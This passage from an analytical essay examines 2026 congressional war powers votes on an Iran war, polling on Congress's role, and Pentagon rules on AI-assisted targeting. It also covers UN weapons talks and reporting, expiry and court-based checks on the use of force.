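Public opinion had a better chance of limiting the Iran war, because the war was unpopular from its first weekend, people followed the news of it, and one of the two parties opposed it. Pollsters also asked about Congress's role, and Ramsay and Gallagher compare the three questions.

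| Poll, 2026 | What the question asked | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 28 February–1 March | Should Trump need Congress's approval for further military action? | 62% | 23% |
| Quinnipiac, 6–8 March | Should he have had approval before attacking? | 59% | 38% |
| Institute for Middle East Understanding, same days | Should Congress pass a resolution that restricts further action and withdraws troops? | 51% | 44% |

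The lowest figure came from an advocacy group whose question described the resolution as in accordance with the Constitution, wording that should have raised support. Ramsay and Gallagher suggest that mentioning troop withdrawal reminded people how hard it is to stop a major war. Support for a principle was eight to eleven points higher than support for a measure with visible consequences. The 73% support for a law requiring human approval of AI strikes may fall in the same way once a bill specifies what the military would have to give up.

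Much of the demand for Congress's approval may also have come from opposition to the war. In the CNN poll, almost as many people disapproved of the decision to attack as thought Trump should need Congress's approval.

Democrats forced repeated votes on withdrawing U.S. forces from the Iran war. The first failed in the Senate on 4 March, with Rand Paul the only Republican in favour, and in the House a day later (The Washington Times, 2026). A House vote in April failed by one vote (Associated Press, *House rejects effort to withdraw U.S. forces from Iran war*, 2026), and another in May failed on a tie (The Jerusalem Post). The House passed a resolution on its fourth attempt, with four Republicans and every Democrat present in favour (Al-Monitor, 2026).

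| House vote, 2026 | For | Against | Total voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 212 | 219 | 431 |
| 16 April | 213 | 214 | 427 |
| May | 212 | 212 | 424 |
| 3 June | 215 | 208 | 423 |

Between March and June the resolution gained three supporters and lost eleven opponents. Eight fewer members voted, so most of the swing came from members no longer voting rather than from members changing their minds. By mid-May, 64% of registered voters thought going to war had been the wrong decision, according to a New York Times–Siena College poll cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

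The Senate agreed to the House's resolution on 23 June by 50 votes to 48. Four Republicans voted for it and two were absent. If both absentees had voted against it, the resolution would have failed on a tie.

*US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*, a Reuters report in Prothom Alo, described the vote as the first time since 1973 that both chambers had passed a resolution directing a president to remove forces from hostilities. That is true only of concurrent resolutions, which do not go to the president. Both chambers had passed joint resolutions, which do, on Yemen in 2019 and on Iran in 2020, but Trump vetoed them.

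The 1973 law allows Congress to order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. But the Supreme Court ruled in a 1983 immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*, that Congress cannot bind the executive with a measure that the president has had no chance to veto. Michigan Public's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026) accordingly describes the June resolution as not legally binding. The resolution's sponsor, the Democrat Gregory Meeks, insisted that it was binding, according to Defense One (2026), while the White House said that it had "no significance" (ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026)). To bind a president who vetoes a resolution, opponents of a war need two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The June resolution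 received 215 votes in the House and 50 in the Senate.

The day after the Senate vote, Trump attended a lunch with Republican senators and criticised the result, and the Senate reversed course on a separate resolution (NPR, 2026, *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war*). The Star had expected the resolution to put pressure on Trump not to resume the war (2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*). The ceasefire collapsed within about a month. On 23 July the House passed a second resolution and, hours later, the Senate blocked a similar one (Zengerle, 2026, *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers*). Two Republicans who had supported earlier resolutions, Paul and Lisa Murkowski, did not vote. In September the Senate rejected another such resolution, which had gained one new Republican supporter (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls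 short in Senate, despite new GOP support*).

The 60-day limit was no more effective. It expired on 1 May, and Trump declared that the April ceasefire had "terminated" the hostilities, although he had imposed a naval blockade on Iran on 13 April. This time the administration did not argue that its forces were safe, and it could hardly have done so. By May the war had killed 13 American service members and injured 404, according to Now Georgia's *US Senate again rejects resolution to force authorization for Iran war*. The same article reports that the administration also made a different claim, that the ceasefire had paused the 60-day clock.

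If the ceasefire only paused the 60-day clock, about 24 days were left, because 36 had passed between 2 March, when the first report was due, and the ceasefire. The clock would then have run out by late August. If the hostilities ended in April, the fighting that resumed by late July would have started a new clock, which would have run out by late September. The war was still going on in late November, and Congress had not authorised it.

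The pace of the bombing raises a further problem for the 1973 law. At the rate of the war's first weeks, roughly 340 targets a day, a president could strike about 20,000 targets within the 60-day limit. Congress wrote that limit with troops in mind, who take weeks to deploy. When software helps produce the target list, a limit measured in days allows far more destruction than it once did.

Public opinion may still have restrained how the United States fought. Americans opposed a ground invasion more strongly than anything else, and Trump did not order one. The likely deaths and expense would explain that just as well as public opposition does.

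### American rules on military AI

Congress has passed no general requirement that a person approve each strike. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is still the Pentagon's own directive. Its strongest provision requires approval from senior civilian officials and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own enters formal development, and again before the military fields it. Some weapons are exempt, such as defences that protect ships and bases under human supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement for urgent military need.

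A defense secretary can rewrite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons without a vote in Congress. Congress has only required the Pentagon to provide information. One law requires it to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and another requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Neither gives Congress much information about a system like Maven, because the directive governs weapons and Maven proposes targets to people.

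Lawmakers have gone furthest on nuclear weapons. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to prohibit spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The defence act for 2025 included a milder statement of policy that people should stay in charge of nuclear decisions. Few politicians or officers wanted to take people out of those decisions, so neither measure shows whether Congress would limit weapons that the armed forces want.

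The debate over conventional targeting has moved beyond whether a person approves the strike. Oliverio reports that witnesses at the congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The proposed review time supports their concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to guarantee five seconds per target, which would total 83 minutes for the first 1,000 targets in Iran. Five seconds is enough to abort an attack that looks wrong, but not to discover that a naval building has become a school.

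*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about its use of AI in targeting and its protections for civilians. One useful figure would be the share of proposed targets that officers reject. If they reject almost none, either the software is excellent or the review is a formality, and a committee could find out which by having independent analysts check a sample. It would also help to know how old the information behind each target was and how long officers spent on it. Polls cannot reveal any of this, and neither would a rule that merely requires a signature.

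### The United Nations and the weapons convention

Internationally, support for rules is broad but has produced little. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* notes that the resolution listed an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict among the dangers. The full Assembly adopted it by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). A year later 163 states backed a new resolution, as reported in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly cannot make binding law on weapons, so states give up little by voting for its resolutions.

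The talks that could have led to a binding treaty took place in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Since 2024, a group of government experts chaired by the Netherlands had been drafting the elements of an agreement. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

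Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on autonomous weapons, ABC News reported. Around 100 countries supported the proposal, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) reports an account of the UN talks by Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official. Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and the delegates worked informally all week. After a night of talks, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The agreed text does not include the word "negotiate", and Russia insisted on dropping "prohibitions and restrictions". UN Secretary-General António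 Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

Public opinion seems to have made no difference in the countries that resisted restrictions on autonomous weapons. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, most Russians and most Americans opposed these weapons. Russians have little means of holding their government to that view. Americans can do so through elections, but probably few base their vote on the wording of a mandate in Geneva.

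Governments that want binding rules could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Rauf thinks the most committed are increasingly prepared to do so if the next two years of talks fail. Supporters of such treaties hope that the stigma they create will restrain even countries that don't join. The evidence for this among voters is mixed. The United States never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and in 2023 President Joe Biden sent the weapons to Ukraine. *Too brutal for war* reports that a plurality of Democrats eventually backed the decision, while a majority of Republicans opposed it. Many voters seem to have judged the weapon by which president was sending it, despite its reputation for indiscriminate harm.

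Timing may matter more than stigma. ICRC (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, points out that the convention's ban on blinding lasers succeeded because states agreed to it before the lasers were in wide use. Armies had less to give up, and the public had not grown used to them. Autonomous weapons are already a harder case, because blinding lasers had limited military value, whereas Ukraine and Russia have made drones central to their war.

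### What each answer about tolerance means for oversight

If tolerance hardens, publicity gradually stops limiting the use of force. Journalists could expose another strike on a school and legislators would hear little from voters about it. Rules would have to be in place before the public stopped caring, and would have to work without public pressure. The democratic objection is that today's voters would be binding later ones, who may know the weapons better and have good reasons for accepting them. Requiring Congress to reconsider the rules every few years answers this objection but gives a hardened public the chance to drop them.

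If tolerance shrinks with exposure, legislatures could rely more on disclosure, because each report of civilian deaths would add to the pressure on officials. But the government would also have more reason to hide the reports. Anger could also lead to bad rules. If people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a pilot's, a legislature might ban an autonomous weapon after a notorious accident even though the weapon killed fewer civilians than the piloted alternative.

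When opposition persists but attention fades, the public can appear to consent. Most Americans still favoured drone strikes after the hostage deaths of 2015, but support was much lower when a pollster mentioned the risk to innocent Americans. Many people had an objection that emerged only when the question raised it. The boat strikes may have reached the same point in 2026, when pollsters almost stopped asking about them while the deaths continued. Officials who look for opposition in recent polls will find little, and latent opinion will deter them less.

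Compulsory votes and annual public hearings on fixed dates are the best remedy for fading public attention, because they give opposition politicians an occasion to object and reporters something to cover even without a scandal. Obama could have avoided a vote on Syria, but his request for one made the opinion of an inattentive public count within days. Congress could also fund a yearly poll with unchanged questions, which would cost very little compared with the weapons.

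The bombing of Iran resumed even though public opposition and attention were high and a whole party contested the war. The same could happen in any of the three cases. Even if exposure never makes the public more tolerant of force, limiting its use also requires representatives with enough votes and a law that a president cannot avoid by redefining its terms.

### Checks that need no outrage

Mandatory reporting is the easiest check to enact. The War Powers Resolution requires a report within 48 hours, and a 2013 law also requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 48 hours about lethal operations outside declared war zones. These reports are due whether or not voters are interested. But they don't require legislators to act, and the committees receive much of the information in secret, so members who are alarmed may be unable to say why in public.

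Expiring authorisations are stronger because they end unless Congress votes to renew them. In September 2001 Congress authorised force against those responsible for the 11 September attacks, with a single vote against and no end date. Four presidents have relied on that authorisation for operations including drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia, and opponents have never assembled the majority needed to end it.

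Time limits on the use of force have two weaknesses. Congress may extend authority routinely, as it did when it renewed Section 702, the law that permits warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. A president also decides when the clock is running, as the Libyan and Iranian cases showed. In 2021 Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would have closed the Libya loophole by counting lethal force as hostilities even when the military applied it remotely or intermittently. It would also have cut the limit from 60 days to 20 and cut off funding automatically when time ran out. The bill did not pass. At the pace of the Iran campaign, 20 days would still allow strikes on about 6,800 targets, so a limit on the number of strikes might suit AI-assisted warfare better than a limit on days.

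In 2016 Obama ordered the government to publish yearly figures on civilian deaths from strikes outside war zones. His administration estimated that 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that tracked the strikes, had counted at least 380. Trump cancelled the requirement in 2019. A separate law still requires the Pentagon to report civilian casualties each year, but it does not cover the CIA.

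The lessons for AI are that a count required by statute outlasts one required by presidential order, and that a count by the agency that fired the missiles needs an outside check. A useful count for AI would also separate targets proposed by software from those found by analysts, and give the number of strikes in each group. Without those totals, readers would see only a list of the software's mistakes or the military's assurance that there were few.

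None of these checks would have stopped the strike on Minab, which happened on the first morning of the war. An expiry date would have come too late, and casualties are counted only after people have died. Only a limit on the age of target data, enforced by the military before the war, could have prevented the strike.

### Experts and courts

Some people think public opinion should have little part in limiting the use of force. Voters cannot tell whether a targeting database is up to date. Their answers on AI weapons shift by tens of percentage points depending on the question's wording, and their answers on Iran mostly followed party lines. Military lawyers, engineers and judges can examine the facts of a strike and apply the same standard to presidents of either party.

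Experts have a better record than the public on detail. An analyst noticed the change at Minab, but nobody acted on the note. Experts inside a government have only as much influence as their place in the chain of command gives them. In 2011 government lawyers disagreed about Libya, and the president took the advice that let him continue the military operation. The officials who review autonomous weapons for the Pentagon work for the secretary, who wants those weapons.

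Courts are more independent but avoid ruling on the use of force. American judges dismissed lawsuits by members of Congress over the bombing of Kosovo in 1999 and of Libya in 2011, ruling that individual members had no standing to sue. In 2010 a judge dismissed a suit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom a drone killed the following year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that Meeks planned to introduce a resolution for the House to sue the Trump administration over Iran. The House as a whole has a better claim to standing than individual members, but judges might still leave the question to the elected branches.

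Israel's Supreme Court has been bolder. In 2006 it refused to ban the army's policy of killing suspected militants, but it required strong evidence about each target, arrest instead where possible, and an independent investigation after each attack. American courts have acted mainly on disclosure. In 2014 a federal appeals court ordered the government to release the legal memorandum behind Awlaki's killing, which voters and legislators could then debate. The Anthropic cases concerned a supplier's rights and did not decide what the military may do with AI.

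Experts and judges can apply limits more consistently than the public can, but in the United States they depend mostly on Congress for the power to do so. In 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto by 284 to 135 in the House and 75 to 18 in the Senate. In 2026 the narrower demand that Trump stop one unpopular war passed by only 215 to 208 in the House and 50 to 48 in the Senate.
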